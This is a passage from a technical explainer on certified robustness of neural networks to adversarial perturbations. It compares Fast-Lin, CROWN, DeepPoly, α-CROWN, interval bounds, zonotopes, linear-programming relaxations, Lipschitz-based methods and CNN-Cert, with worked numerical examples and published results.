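- A₁ = A₂·W₂·D₁ = (1.5, 0.5),
- A₀ = A₁·W₁ = (2, 1).

Both entries of A₂ are positive, so only lower lines come into play and h₂ is zero. The constants are −1 from the last bias and 0.5 × (−0.25) = −0.125 from the bias of y2. Fast-Lin has therefore proved that

g(x) ≥ 2·x1 + x2 − 1.125

everywhere in the ball. The right-hand side is 0.875 at x0, and the worst perturbation lowers it by 0.25 × (2 + 1) = 0.75. The remaining 0.125 is positive, so the radius 0.25 is certified.

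The bound is lowest at (0.75, −0.25), where it is 0.375 below the actual margin of 0.5. This gap comes entirely from y2. At this input y2 is −0.75, so its ReLU outputs zero, but the lower line is at −0.1875, and the last layer doubles the difference.

For any ε between 0.125 and 0.5, the same calculation gives the lower bound 1 − 4ε + 1/(32ε). This bound reaches zero at ε = (1 + √1.5)/8 ≈ 0.278, which is the radius that bisection finds. That radius is larger than the 0.158 that the product bound certifies in ℓ∞, but only a little over half of the exact distortion, 0.5.

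### CROWN frees the slope of the lower line

The best upper line for an unstable ReLU is the one that joins the two ends of its graph, because any line above the graph is above both ends and so lies above that line too. No single lower line is best for every z. Every line az with a slope a between 0 and 1 stays below the ReLU, but a slope of 0 matches it exactly for negative z, while a slope of 1 does so for positive z.

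Fast-Lin always sets a to u/(u − l). In CROWN, Zhang and colleagues allow any value from 0 to 1 and choose it for each neuron separately by a simple rule:

- a = 1 if u ≥ |l|,
- a = 0 if u < |l|.

CROWN's rule minimises the area between the lower line and the ReLU. For a line of slope a, this area is a·l²/2 to the left of zero and (1 − a)·u²/2 to the right. The sum is linear in a, so it is smallest at a = 0 if l² is larger than u², and at a = 1 if u² is larger. The minimum is min(l², u²)/2, while Fast-Lin's line leaves u|l|/2. With l = −0.75 and u = 0.25, CROWN's slope of 0 leaves an area of 0.031, and Fast-Lin's slope of 0.25 leaves 0.094, three times as much. The two areas are the same if u and |l| are equal.

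Back-substitution works as before, except that a neuron's slope now depends on whether the bound uses its upper or lower line. In a lower bound, CROWN multiplies positive combined weights by the slope a and negative ones by u/(u − l). The constants still come only from the upper lines, because the lower lines all pass through the origin. Fast-Lin is the special case of CROWN in which a = u/(u − l) for every unstable neuron.

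In the example network, the range of y2 is centred on −0.25, so more of it lies below zero than above for every ε, and CROWN always uses the slope 0. The term 2·ReLU(y2) then contributes nothing to the lower bound, which becomes 2·x1 − 1. This is the same bound that gave the exact distortion in the hand calculation, so CROWN certifies the full radius of 0.5. The table compares the lower bounds on the margin at several radii.

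| ε in ℓ∞ | Range of y2 | Fast-Lin's slope | Fast-Lin's bound | CROWN's bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | [−0.45, −0.05] | always off | 0.800 | 0.800 |
| 0.20 | [−0.65, 0.15] | 0.188 | 0.356 | 0.600 |
| 0.25 | [−0.75, 0.25] | 0.250 | 0.125 | 0.500 |
| 0.30 | [−0.85, 0.35] | 0.292 | −0.096 | 0.400 |
| 0.40 | [−1.05, 0.55] | 0.344 | −0.522 | 0.200 |

CROWN's bound is also the true minimum of the margin at each of these radii, because one perturbation can both lower x1 and keep y2 negative. The zero line therefore equals the ReLU's output at the point where the margin is smallest.

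Changing the norm changes only ‖A₀‖_q, in both the margin and the pre-activation bounds. The certified radii for the three common norms are as follows.

| Norm | Product bound | Fast-Lin | CROWN | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 0.158 | 0.278 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| ℓ2 | 0.224 | 0.352 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| ℓ1 | 0.224 | 0.413 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The product bound uses its ℓ2 radius for ℓ1 as well, which is valid because an ℓ1 ball lies inside the ℓ2 ball of the same radius. Fast-Lin does better in ℓ2 and ℓ1 than in ℓ∞ because an ℓ2 or ℓ1 perturbation cannot change both coordinates by the full ε, so the weight that the sloped line puts on x2 loosens the bound less.

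### The cost

Zhang and colleagues give CROWN's time complexity as O(m²n³) for a network with m layers of n neurons. To bound all the neurons of layer k, the algorithm back-substitutes through the k − 1 layers before it. Each layer it passes through requires multiplying two n × n matrices, which takes on the order of n³ operations. The total number of these multiplications, summed over all m layers, grows as m².

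Both papers compare the work of back-substitution to forward propagation, but for a layer of 1,024 neurons, each step is comparable to passing a batch of 1,024 inputs through the layer rather than one. The step multiplies two 1,024 × 1,024 matrices, which takes about a billion multiplications, while passing one input through the layer takes about a million. Bisection repeats the whole calculation at every radius it tries.

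Most of the computation goes into the pre-activation bounds of the hidden layers. The margin is a single output, so back-substitution for it multiplies a row vector by a matrix at each layer, which takes only n² operations per layer.

Fast-Lin requires computation of the same order as CROWN, but it needs only one set of matrices for the upper and lower bounds, whereas CROWN needs two. Fast-Lin's matrices also do not depend on the signs of later weights, so it can save the products computed for one layer and extend them to the next. CROWN may use a neuron's upper line for one output and its lower line for another, so it cannot reuse the earlier products. In the 2018 experiments on large ReLU networks, CROWN took up to about twice as long as Fast-Lin.

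### Activations other than the ReLU

Back-substitution also works with activation functions other than ReLU, as long as two lines enclose the function between l and u. Zhang and colleagues give rules for finding these lines for the sigmoid, the hyperbolic tangent (tanh) and the arctangent. All three are S-shaped, curving upwards to the left of zero and downwards to the right.

If the whole range lies to the right of zero, the line joining the two ends of the curve lies below the curve, and any tangent lies above it. If the whole range lies to the left of zero, the joining line lies above the curve and any tangent lies below it. If the range contains zero, the upper line starts at the left end of the curve and touches it at a point d to the right of zero. The lower line starts at the right end and touches the curve to the left of zero. There is no formula for d, so the algorithm finds it by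 binary search. For tanh between −1 and 1, the upper line touches the curve at about d = 0.46 and has a slope of 0.82. If d would lie beyond u, the algorithm uses the line joining the two ends of the curve as the upper line.

Unlike the ReLU, these functions are never exactly linear, so every neuron contributes some error, even when its range lies well away from zero.

CROWN can also use parabolas instead of straight lines. For an unstable ReLU, the parabola z(z − l)/(u − l) lies below the graph and touches it at l, 0 and u, which no straight line can do. The resulting bound is a quadratic function of an earlier layer's outputs, which is hard to minimise in general. Zhang and colleagues make the lower bound convex by combining parabolas below the activation with straight lines above it. They then minimise it by projected gradient descent, which repeatedly takes a step downhill and returns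 to the allowed region.

In a network with one hidden layer, the quadratic bound depends directly on the input. In deeper networks, Zhang and colleagues stop the substitution at an earlier hidden layer and use the ranges of its outputs as constraints, which loses some of the connections between neurons that full back-substitution would preserve. Gradient descent approaches the minimum from above, so a strict proof must allow for the remaining error. The linear version has no such error because the dual-norm formula gives its minimum directly.

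### DeepPoly, the same relaxation from program analysis

Singh and colleagues reached the same relaxation independently in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (2019), which introduced DeepPoly. They started from abstract interpretation, a technique for proving properties of computer programs. It analyses a program on many inputs at once by tracking a description of the possible values at each step, which must include every value that can occur.

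DeepPoly describes each neuron by two numbers, l and u, that bound its value, and by two linear expressions in the previous layer's neurons, one a lower bound and the other an upper bound. It tightens l and u by substituting these expressions backwards through the layers until it reaches the input. For an unstable ReLU, the upper expression is again the line through (l, 0) and (u, u), and the lower one has slope 0 or 1, whichever leaves the smaller area between the two lines. DeepPoly therefore certifies the same ℓ∞ radius of 0.5 on the example network.

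The bounds above are proven for exact arithmetic, but a computer rounds the result of every operation, and the rounding errors could turn a slightly negative bound into a slightly positive one. DeepPoly's implementation prevents this by rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up.

In *Fast and Complete*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) treat CROWN and DeepPoly as members of a class they call linear relaxation based perturbation analysis (LiRPA).

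### Where the adaptive rule goes wrong

The adaptive rule of CROWN and DeepPoly minimises an area, but the certificate depends on the height of the line at the worst input. A small change to the example network shows the difference. Changing the −0.25 in y2 to +0.25 raises the margin at x0 from 1 to 1.5, because the second term is now positive there. The exact ℓ∞ distortion is still 0.5, since an attacker can switch y2 off by lowering x2 and bring the margin to zero at (0.5, −0.5).

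The range of y2 is now [0.25 − 2ε, 0.25 + 2ε]. More of it lies above zero than below, so CROWN uses a lower bounding line with slope 1. This line fits the ReLU well over most of the range, but the worst perturbation pushes y2 to the lower end, where the line is farthest below the ReLU. Once y2 is unstable, CROWN's lower bound on the margin becomes 1.5 − 6ε, so it certifies only ε = 0.25. Fast-Lin's formula is unchanged, and it certifies 0.278. A slope of 0 would give the exact value, 0.5.

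Sometimes neither 0 nor 1 is a good choice. Consider a margin with a single input,

f(x) = ReLU(x) − ½·ReLU(x + 2) + 1.25,

at x0 = 0. This function is never below 0.25, so there is no adversarial example at any distance. For ε up to 2, the second neuron is always on and f(x) equals ReLU(x) − x/2 + 0.25. The first neuron ranges over [−ε, ε], and replacing it by the line az gives the lower bound 0.25 − |a − ½|·ε. Fast-Lin uses a = ½, which cancels the other term completely, and it certifies a radius of 2.5. CROWN uses a = 1 and certifies only 0.5, a fifth as much. The slope 0 would do no better.

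These functions are constructed examples, and CROWN tends to give tighter bounds on trained networks. Zhang and colleagues found that its certified radii were up to 28% larger than Fast-Lin's, but these are averages over 100 test images, so Fast-Lin may still be ahead on some individual inputs. *On the tightness of linear relaxation based robustness certification methods* (Tang, 2022) also concludes that the tightness of such relaxations can depend heavily on the configuration of the trained network.

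Since both algorithms are sound, one can run both and keep the larger radius. Tang describes another combination, IBP-Lin, which computes both simple ranges and linear bounds and keeps the tighter of the two at each layer. On the modified example network, IBP-Lin recovers the exact radius because the simple range for the output of y2's ReLU has a lower limit of zero, while a line of slope 1 allows negative values.

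### α-CROWN: optimising the slopes

The method now known as α-CROWN, which Xu and colleagues introduced as optimised LiRPA, searches for the slopes that give the largest lower bound on the margin, instead of choosing them by a fixed rule. Each unstable neuron has its own slope α between 0 and 1, and back-substitution and the dual-norm formula give a valid lower bound for any choice of these slopes.

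The algorithm adjusts the slopes α by gradient ascent. Calculating the bound takes only matrix products, choices based on sign, and a norm, so the software used to train neural networks can also compute how the bound changes with each α. At each step, the algorithm moves every slope a little in the direction that raises the bound, then resets any slope that has left the range from 0 to 1.

On the modified example network with ε = 0.4, the lower bound as a function of the slope α of y2 is 0.2 − 1.1α. Gradient ascent starts from CROWN's choice of α = 1, where the bound is −0.9 and certifies nothing. The derivative is −1.1, so a step of size 0.5 moves α to 0.45, where the bound is −0.295. The next step would take α below zero, so the algorithm sets it to 0. This gives a bound of 0.2, the true minimum of the margin at this radius. Gradient ascent also moves towards the slope of ½ that the single-input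 function needs.

All three bounds in this calculation, −0.9, −0.295 and 0.2, are valid. The optimisation in α-CROWN can stop at any time, use a poor step size or return slopes that are not the best, and the resulting bound is still proven, though it may be looser. The heuristic search in SeqLip, by contrast, is sound only if it finds the worst case. An α-CROWN implementation that starts from CROWN's slopes and keeps the best bound it has found is never looser than CROWN at the same radius.

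The slopes also affect the pre-activation bounds. A better slope in the first layer can narrow the range of a neuron in the second, which brings the two lines around that neuron closer together or shows that the neuron is stable. Xu and colleagues therefore optimise the pre-activation bounds together with the final bound. A 2019 result of Salman and colleagues implies that, if the pre-activation bounds were held fixed, the best slopes would give exactly the same bound as a linear program that uses the triangle relaxation of every ReLU. Because α-CROWN also tightens the pre-activation bounds, it can give a tighter final bound than a linear program built on the original ones.

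α-CROWN takes many times as long as a single run of CROWN because each step of gradient ascent repeats the back-substitution and also computes gradients. But its matrix products run efficiently on graphics processors, which do little to speed up the usual solvers for linear programs. Xu and colleagues developed the method for branch and bound, where a verifier may have to bound thousands of subproblems for one input.

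## Which other relaxations certify an input, and how do they differ?

Fast-Lin and CROWN enclose each unstable ReLU between two straight lines and substitute those lines back to the input. Other certifiers use less information about each neuron to reduce computation, or more to tighten the bounds. A separate group of methods bounds the gradient of the margin over the ball instead of the margin itself.

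### Interval bound propagation: one range per neuron

Interval bound propagation (IBP), which Gowal and colleagues used in 2018 to train robust networks, keeps only a lower and an upper bound for each neuron. It computes each layer's bounds from those of the previous layer, which it then discards.

If the inputs to a layer have ranges with centres c and half-widths r, the ranges of the pre-activations have centres Wc + b and half-widths |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. IBP then applies the ReLU to both ends of each range. For a layer of 1,024 neurons, computing Wc and |W|r takes about two million multiplications, while one step of back-substitution for all the layer's neurons takes about a billion.

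On the example network, IBP loses the cancellation in y1 as well as the one in y2 that back-substitution preserves. With ε = 0.2, a1 and a2 range over [0.6, 1.4], so IBP gives y1 the range [1.2, 2.8], although y1 equals 2·x1 and never falls below 1.6. IBP's lower bound on the margin is 1 − 4ε, so it certifies a radius of 0.25, half the exact distortion.

Even so, IBP never certifies a smaller ℓ∞ radius than the product of the row-sum norms. Let the vector δ contain the largest distance each neuron's output can move from its value at x0. The next layer's weights W turn these distances into at most |W|δ, whose largest entry is at most the row-sum norm of W times the largest entry of δ. The ReLU cannot increase them. The margin can therefore fall by at most the product of the norms times ε, and usually by less, because IBP also uses the fact that a ReLU's output cannot be negative. On the example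 network, the row-sum product certifies a radius of only 0.083. On other networks, the ℓ2 product bound divided by √d can still be larger than IBP's radius, because spectral norms account for cancellation between positive and negative weights within a layer and |W| does not.

Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, describe IBP as back-substitution that stops after one layer. Back-substitution can also stop after k layers and treat the ranges found there as input ranges. A larger k preserves more of the dependencies between neurons but takes more computation.

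### Zonotopes: ranges with shared noise terms

A zonotope tracks the sources of uncertainty in each neuron by representing its value as a constant plus a weighted sum of noise terms e1, e2 and so on, each between −1 and 1. Because neurons share these noise terms, their uncertainties can cancel.

With ε = 0.25, the inputs of the example network are x1 = 1 + 0.25·e1 and x2 = 0.25·e2. Both first-layer neurons are always on, so adding and subtracting them gives

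y1 = 2 + 0.5·e1 and y2 = −0.25 + 0.5·e2.

The e2 terms cancel in y1, and the e1 terms cancel in y2. The neuron y2 ranges over [−0.75, 0.25] and is unstable. Its ReLU lies between two parallel lines of slope 0.25 with a vertical gap of 0.1875. The zonotope represents this band by its middle line plus a new noise term for half the gap:

ReLU(y2) = 0.25·y2 + 0.09375 + 0.09375·e3.

The margin becomes 1.0625 + 0.5·e1 + 0.25·e2 + 0.1875·e3. Setting every noise term to −1 gives the minimum, 0.125, which is also Fast-Lin's bound at this radius.

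Gehr and colleagues introduced zonotopes to neural network verification in 2018 with AI2, a verifier based on abstract interpretation. Singh and colleagues published DeepZ later that year. Salman and colleagues report that AI2 used a suboptimal relaxation of the ReLU, and that DeepZ used a better one and significantly outperformed AI2. DeepZ uses the same parallel lines as Fast-Lin and gives numerically identical bounds, although it works forwards from the input while Fast-Lin works backwards. Neurify, also from 2018, uses these lines too and adds a branch-and-bound search that can return an adversarial example.

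A zonotope's two lines have to be parallel because a noise term adds the same amount of uncertainty at every value of y2. CROWN's two lines usually have different slopes, so a zonotope cannot represent the region between them exactly. A zonotope also cannot represent an ℓ2 ball exactly, because its faces are flat. Fast-Lin avoids this problem by applying the dual-norm formula at the input.

Each neuron needs one coefficient for every input coordinate and one for every unstable neuron in earlier layers. If most neurons are unstable, the matrix products take on the order of m²n³ operations for m layers of n neurons, the same order as CROWN. If few neurons are unstable, there are fewer noise terms and the computation takes fewer operations.

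### The triangle relaxation as a linear program

Fast-Lin and CROWN must settle on one lower line for each unstable neuron before they know which input will be the worst. Ehlers (2017) proposed a relaxation that keeps two lower lines at once. For a neuron with pre-activation z and output a, it requires

a ≥ 0, a ≥ z and a ≤ u/(u − l) · (z − l).

These three inequalities describe a triangle with corners at (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). The triangle is the smallest convex set that contains the graph of the ReLU between l and u.

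The certifier treats the input coordinates and all the neurons' values as variables and uses a solver to find the smallest margin that satisfies every constraint. For an ℓ∞ ball, the objective and constraints are linear, so this is a linear program. For an ℓ2 ball, the limit on the perturbation's length is quadratic. The problem is still convex, but it needs a more general solver.

On the example network, the linear program allows y2's ReLU to output zero at the worst input, and it certifies the exact radius of 0.5. It also certifies 0.5 on the modified network, where the bias of y2 is +0.25 and CROWN, with a slope of 1, certifies only 0.25.

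The linear program is still a relaxation, and it can fail even when there is no adversarial example at all. The single-input function from the previous section,

f(x) = ReLU(x) − ½·ReLU(x + 2) + 1.25,

is never below 0.25. With ε = 3 around x0 = 0, the pre-activation x + 2 ranges over [−1, 5], so its upper line has the value 2.5 at x = 0, where the ReLU's real output is 2. The program can therefore choose x = 0 and an output of 2.5, which lowers the margin to zero. It certifies a radius of 3 and no more.

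The tightest version of this bound also requires computing l and u with linear programs, two for each neuron after the first hidden layer. Salman and colleagues did this on a cluster with 1,000 CPU nodes, and their experiments took more than 22 CPU-years. It takes less computation to find the hidden layers' bounds with a fast method and solve a linear program only for the margin.

In 2018, Weng and colleagues compared Fast-Lin with linear programming on a two-layer MNIST network with 1,024 neurons per layer. Linear programming certified an average ℓ∞ radius of 0.0339 in 20.8 seconds per image, while Fast-Lin certified 0.0308 in 0.16 seconds. The linear-programming radius was therefore 10% larger but took about 130 times as long to compute. In ℓ2, it was 19% larger but took 195 seconds. Their linear-programming baselines were computationally infeasible on networks with more than 4,000 neurons.

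### Wong and Kolter's dual

Every minimisation linear program has a dual, a second program that maximises a lower bound on the first program's minimum. Any permitted choice of the dual variables gives a valid lower bound, so a certifier can choose them by a formula and skip the solver. Wong and Kolter did this in *Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope* (2017) and also used the resulting bounds for training.

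The dual variables are multipliers for the constraints. In the example network, let a be the output of y2's ReLU, which appears in the margin as 2a. The triangle requires a ≥ 0 and a ≥ y2. Multiplying the first inequality by 2 − q and the second by q, with q between 0 and 2, and adding the results gives

2a ≥ q·y2.

This is the lower line of slope α = q/2, so choosing the multipliers sets its slope. With ε = 0.25, the lower bound on the margin is 0.5 − 1.5α. A slope of 0 gives 0.5, the same value as the linear program, and Fast-Lin's slope of 0.25 gives 0.125.

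In a deeper network, Salman and colleagues fix the slopes, then compute the remaining multipliers from the output towards the input. Apart from a change of sign, these multipliers are the combined weights of back-substitution. Wong and Kolter chose the slope u/(u − l), the same as Fast-Lin's, so their procedure for computing layer bounds is also the same. With CROWN's adaptive slopes, the dual calculation becomes CROWN.

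Weng and colleagues call the agreement with Wong and Kolter's method a coincidence, because the two groups had different reasons for using parallel lines. Weng and colleagues chose them to save computation, while Wong and Kolter justified them through the dual problem. Wong and Kolter also search for the largest certified radius by Newton's method instead of bisection.

Salman and colleagues prove that the best multipliers give exactly the value of the linear program, so working with the dual cannot improve on the triangle relaxation. Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) tried a different dual, which attaches multipliers to the exact equations a = ReLU(z) instead of the relaxed inequalities. For ReLU networks its best value is still the same, because each neuron contributes a linear function of z and a once the multipliers are fixed. A linear function has the same minimum over the ReLU's graph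 as over the smallest convex set containing that graph, which is the triangle.

### Which method is tighter?

The linear program gives bounds at least as tight as those of the other methods, provided that it also computes the hidden layers' bounds. For given l and u, the triangle lies inside the region that each of the other methods allows. Tighter l and u also make the triangle smaller, so the advantage carries over from one layer to the next.

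Among the methods looser than the linear program, Salman and colleagues rank CROWN and DeepPoly as tighter than Fast-Lin, DeepZ and Neurify, and IBP as the loosest but the one that takes the least computation. This order usually holds, but it can change on a particular input. The table gives the certified ℓ∞ radii for the three small functions used so far.

| Method | Shape allowed for an unstable ReLU | Work for m layers of n neurons | Example network | Modified network | Single-input function |
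|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | rectangle | order mn² | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Fast-Lin, DeepZ | parallelogram | order m²n³ | 0.278 | 0.278 | 2.5 |
| CROWN, DeepPoly | triangle with one lower line | order m²n³ | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Linear program | triangle with both lower lines | up to two programs per hidden neuron | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3 |
| Exact distortion | the graph itself | exponential in the worst case | 0.5 | 0.5 | unlimited |

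IBP can certify a larger radius than both Fast-Lin and CROWN. The function ReLU(x) + 0.1 is positive everywhere, and IBP proves this by using zero as the lower bound on the ReLU's output. At x0 = 0, Fast-Lin uses a line of slope ½ and certifies a radius of 0.2, while CROWN uses a slope of 1 and certifies 0.1. IBP-Lin, the combination Tang describes, avoids this kind of loss.

The framework of Salman and colleagues covers relaxations that treat each neuron separately, including those for sigmoid, tanh and some max-pooling layers. It does not cover semidefinite relaxations, methods that relax several neurons together, or methods that bound the local Lipschitz constant.

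### Fast-Lip: bounding the gradient over the ball

ECLipsE-Gen-Local bounds a local Lipschitz constant, which holds only within a region, here the ball around x0, and can be much smaller than the global constant. In 2017, Hein and Andriushchenko derived robustness guarantees from local Lipschitz constants for differentiable networks with one hidden layer. Fast-Lip, which Weng and colleagues introduced alongside Fast-Lin, extends the approach to deeper ReLU networks.

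If L bounds the local Lipschitz constant of the margin within distance ε of x0, the certified radius is

min(g(x0)/L, ε).

The minimum is necessary because L holds only inside the ball. A larger ball allows a larger certified radius but usually also increases L, so one has to try several values of ε.

Fast-Lip first uses Fast-Lin's procedure to find out which neurons are unstable. Then it bounds each partial derivative of the margin separately. In a network with one hidden layer, the derivative with respect to input coordinate k is

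Σ vᵢ·sᵢ·Wᵢₖ,

where vᵢ is the outgoing weight of neuron i and sᵢ is 1 if the neuron is on and 0 if it is off. Stable neurons contribute a fixed amount. To find the largest possible derivative, Fast-Lip switches on exactly those unstable neurons with a positive product vᵢ·Wᵢₖ. For the smallest, it switches on those with a negative product. It takes the larger absolute value for each coordinate and computes the dual norm of the resulting vector, which is an upper bound on the local Lipschitz constant.

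On the example network, when ε is above 0.125 and at most 0.5, only y2 is unstable. The gradient is (2, 0) where y2 is off and (2, 4) where it is on. In ℓ∞ the bound is therefore L = 6, which is no better than the true global constant, and Fast-Lip certifies a radius of 0.167. When ε is 0.125 or less, y2 is always off and L drops to 2, but the certified radius cannot exceed 0.125.

For deeper networks, Fast-Lip multiplies the matrices one layer at a time and passes on a range for each entry of the product. The result can depend on where the multiplication starts. L = 6 comes from starting at the input, where the product of the first two weight matrices has 2 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere. Starting at the output gives the derivatives with respect to a1 and a2 the ranges [1, 3] and [−1, 1]. Their sum and difference then both appear to range over [0, 4], although the sum is always 2. This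 gives L = 8 and a radius of 0.125. Weng and colleagues recommend starting at the output because it takes less computation when the margin is a single output and the input is, for example, an MNIST image with 784 values.

### Tighter gradient bounds

Fast-Lip loses information about gradients in the same way that IBP loses information about neuron values, by reducing each intermediate result to a range. Huan Zhang, Pengchuan Zhang and Hsieh reduced this loss in *RecurJac* (2018). Their algorithm also starts at the output, but uses the bounds from all the layers it has already processed instead of only the most recent ones. A version that starts at the input is usually slightly tighter but much slower.

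In 2022, Shi and colleagues applied linear bound propagation, the technique behind CROWN, to the gradient. The chain rule multiplies the gradient by a weight matrix and then by the neurons' slopes at each layer, so one can treat this computation as a second network attached to the original. The only difficult step is at an unstable neuron, where the derivative J with respect to the neuron's output is multiplied by an unknown slope s between 0 and 1, and J may also vary over the ball.

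If J is never negative, the product s·J lies between 0 and J, and both limits are already linear. If J is never positive, it lies between J and 0. Only when J can have either sign is there anything to relax. Suppose J lies between −1.5 and 1.5. RecurJac then uses the whole interval from −1.5 to 1.5 for the product, whatever the value of J. Shi and colleagues instead use the sloped lines

0.5·J − 0.75 ≤ s·J ≤ 0.5·J + 0.75,

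which are only half as far apart.

These lines are the tightest possible at every J. The exact upper limit of s·J is max(J, 0), which is convex, and the exact lower limit is min(J, 0), which is concave, so the best linear bound for each is the line joining the two ends of its graph. This leaves no slope to optimise, unlike in α-CROWN. On the example network, the method gives L = 6 even though it starts at the output, because it substitutes the weight matrices into one another before computing any range.

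Shi and colleagues tested their method on small three-layer networks with 16 inputs. With 32 neurons per hidden layer, the exact local Lipschitz constant was 12.13. Their bound was 12.28, RecurJac's was 12.38 and the product bound was 24.31. With 128 neurons per layer, their bound was 35.66, while RecurJac's was 47.23, only slightly below the product bound of 49.39. The solver LipMIP found the exact constant on the narrowest network but could not finish within 1,000 seconds on the wider ones.

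On a three-layer MNIST network, the average Lipschitz constants over 100 test images were 3,257 for the product bound, 1,091 for RecurJac and 688 for the new method. Splitting neurons into cases for up to a minute lowered the new method's average to 397. The experiments did not compare certified radii, so they show which gradient bound is tighter but not whether any of them would certify more than CROWN. Shi and colleagues also mention ZLip, which applies zonotopes to the gradient and focuses on generative models.

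Gradient bounds can also be used to prove properties that a bound on the margin cannot. If a partial derivative is positive over a whole region, the output can only rise as that input rises. For a network that predicts whether a person has a high income, Shi and colleagues proved that the high-income score rises with weekly working hours for 98 of 100 test examples. RecurJac could prove this for 95.

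### What a gradient bound loses, and when it wins

On the example network, even the exact local Lipschitz constant certifies only 0.167, a third of the true distortion. The margin has a slope of 4 in x2 only where x2 is above 0.125. A perturbation from x0 has to raise x2 to reach that region, and raising x2 there increases the margin. Lowering x2 from x0 does not change the margin. A Lipschitz constant does not include where in the ball each slope occurs, so the certificate has to allow for a perturbation that lowers x2 and loses 4 units of margin per unit of change. CROWN's bound of 2·x1 − 1 avoids this because it uses the value of y2's ReLU, which cannot fall below zero.

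Using a different constant at each distance from x0 recovers some of the loss. The slope is at most 2 up to a distance of 0.125 and at most 6 beyond it, so the margin falls by at most 0.25 + 6(ε − 0.125). This bound reaches 1 at ε = 0.25, which is better than 0.167 but only half the exact distortion.

The advantage of a gradient bound is that it starts from the exact margin at x0. A linear relaxation can lie below the true margin even there, because it pays for every unstable neuron at once. Consider

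g(x) = 1 − ReLU(x1) − ReLU(x2)

at x0 = (0, 0), with perturbations measured in ℓ1. Both partial derivatives lie between −1 and 0. The dual norm for ℓ1 is the largest absolute entry, so L is 1 and Fast-Lip certifies the exact radius, 1. The linear program allows each ReLU to rise to ½(x + ε), so its lower bound on the margin is already 1 − ε at x0 and falls to 1 − 1.5ε at the worst point. It certifies only 0.667. With n such terms instead of two, it certifies 2/(n + 1), while Fast-Lip still certifies 1.

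Weng and colleagues found the same effect in trained networks. On the two-layer MNIST network with 1,024 neurons per layer, Fast-Lip's average ℓ1 radius was 5.10, compared with 4.47 for linear programming and 3.88 for Fast-Lin. In ℓ∞, Fast-Lip's average radius on the same network was smaller than Fast-Lin's, 0.0251 compared with 0.0308. For ℓ∞, the dual norm adds up 784 separate worst cases, and usually no single combination of on and off neurons can produce them all.

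Fast-Lip also deteriorates faster than Fast-Lin with depth. With three layers, its ℓ1 radius was already smaller, at 2.26 compared with Fast-Lin's 2.60. In ℓ∞, Fast-Lin's radius was 1.2 times Fast-Lip's on the two-layer MNIST network, 3.1 times on a four-layer one and about 17 times on a seven-layer network for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs.

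## How do the methods carry over to convolutional networks?

A convolutional layer computes a linear map followed by a ReLU, just as a fully connected layer does, so the relaxations apply to it unchanged. Only the weight matrix is structured differently. A convolution slides a small grid of weights, the kernel, across the image and computes a weighted sum at each position, so each output neuron depends on a small patch of the input and all positions share the same weights.

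A convolutional layer with a 3×3 kernel might take a 32×32 grid with 64 values (channels) at each position and return a grid of the same size. The kernel holds 36,864 weights. The full matrix for the same linear map is 65,536 × 65,536. Its 4.3 billion entries take up about 17 gigabytes in single precision, though at most 576 entries in each row are non-zero. On a 224×224 grid, the matrix would take up about 41 terabytes.

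### Back-substitution as a transposed convolution

A certifier can avoid the matrix by working with the kernel directly. Take an image of four pixels in a row and the kernel (2, −1), which gives

z1 = 2·x1 − x2, z2 = 2·x2 − x3 and z3 = 2·x3 − x4.

Let the margin be ReLU(z1) − ReLU(z2) + 2·ReLU(z3) + 1. At x0 = (1, 1, 1, 2), the pre-activations are 1, 1 and 0. An ℓ∞ perturbation of size ε = 0.1 can move each of them by up to 0.3, so the first two neurons stay active and the third is unstable. Fast-Lin gives the third neuron a slope of ½, so the combined weights on z1, z2 and z3 are 1, −1 and 1.

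To reach the input, we place a copy of the kernel at each neuron's position, multiply it by that neuron's combined weight, and add up the copies:

| | x1 | x2 | x3 | x4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From z1, weight 1 | 2 | −1 | | |
| From z2, weight −1 | | −2 | 1 | |
| From z3, weight 1 | | | 2 | −1 |
| Sum | 2 | −3 | 3 | −1 |

The margin is therefore at least 2·x1 − 3·x2 + 3·x3 − x4 + 1 in the ball. This function equals 1 at x0 and can fall by at most 0.1 × 9 = 0.9, so the margin stays positive and the radius 0.1 is certified. The operation in the table is a transposed convolution. Training software uses it to compute gradients, so fast implementations for graphics processors (GPUs) already exist.

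The combined weights no longer repeat from position to position, because every neuron has its own bounds l and u, so a certifier has to keep a separate patch of weights for each neuron it bounds. With 3×3 kernels, the patch is 3 pixels wide after one layer, 5 after two and 7 after three, and it keeps growing until it covers the whole image.

### CNN-Cert

In *CNN-Cert*, Boopathy, Weng and colleagues (2018) built a certifier that stores these patches instead of full matrices. They compared it with Fast-Lin run on the equivalent fully connected network. The averages below are for ten MNIST images on a four-layer network with 8,680 hidden neurons.

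| Method | ℓ∞ radius | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|
| CNN-Cert, adaptive slopes | 0.0491 | 2.33 |
| Fast-Lin | 0.0406 | 9.03 |
| Dual linear program | 0.0456 | 853 |
| Best attack | 0.1488 | – |

The 21% gain in radius over Fast-Lin comes from CROWN's adaptive slopes, not from the treatment of convolutions. With Fast-Lin's parallel lines, CNN-Cert returned 0.0406, the same radius as Fast-Lin. CNN-Cert also certified a larger radius than the linear program, presumably because that baseline used looser pre-activation bounds. A linear program with equally good bounds cannot be looser than CNN-Cert.

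For m layers with n filters each, k×k kernels and an image r pixels wide, Boopathy and colleagues give a running time of order r²m⁶k⁴n³, compared with r⁶m²n³ for the fully connected version. The ratio is (mk/r)⁴, so the advantage disappears once the patches are about as wide as the image. The measured times fit this pattern. For the ℓ2 norm, CNN-Cert was 10.5 times as fast as Fast-Lin on the four-layer network but only 4.5 times as fast on a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network. Against a version of Fast-Lin that skips the zeros in the matrices, the speed-ups were 5.0 and 1.4.

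### Batch normalisation, average pooling and residual connections

During training, batch normalisation rescales each channel using the mean and variance of the current batch. After training, the network uses fixed averages instead, so the layer multiplies each channel by one constant and adds another. One can fold both constants into the kernel and bias of the preceding convolution without loosening the bounds.

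Average pooling replaces each small window of neurons by its mean. It is also linear, so back-substitution handles it exactly.

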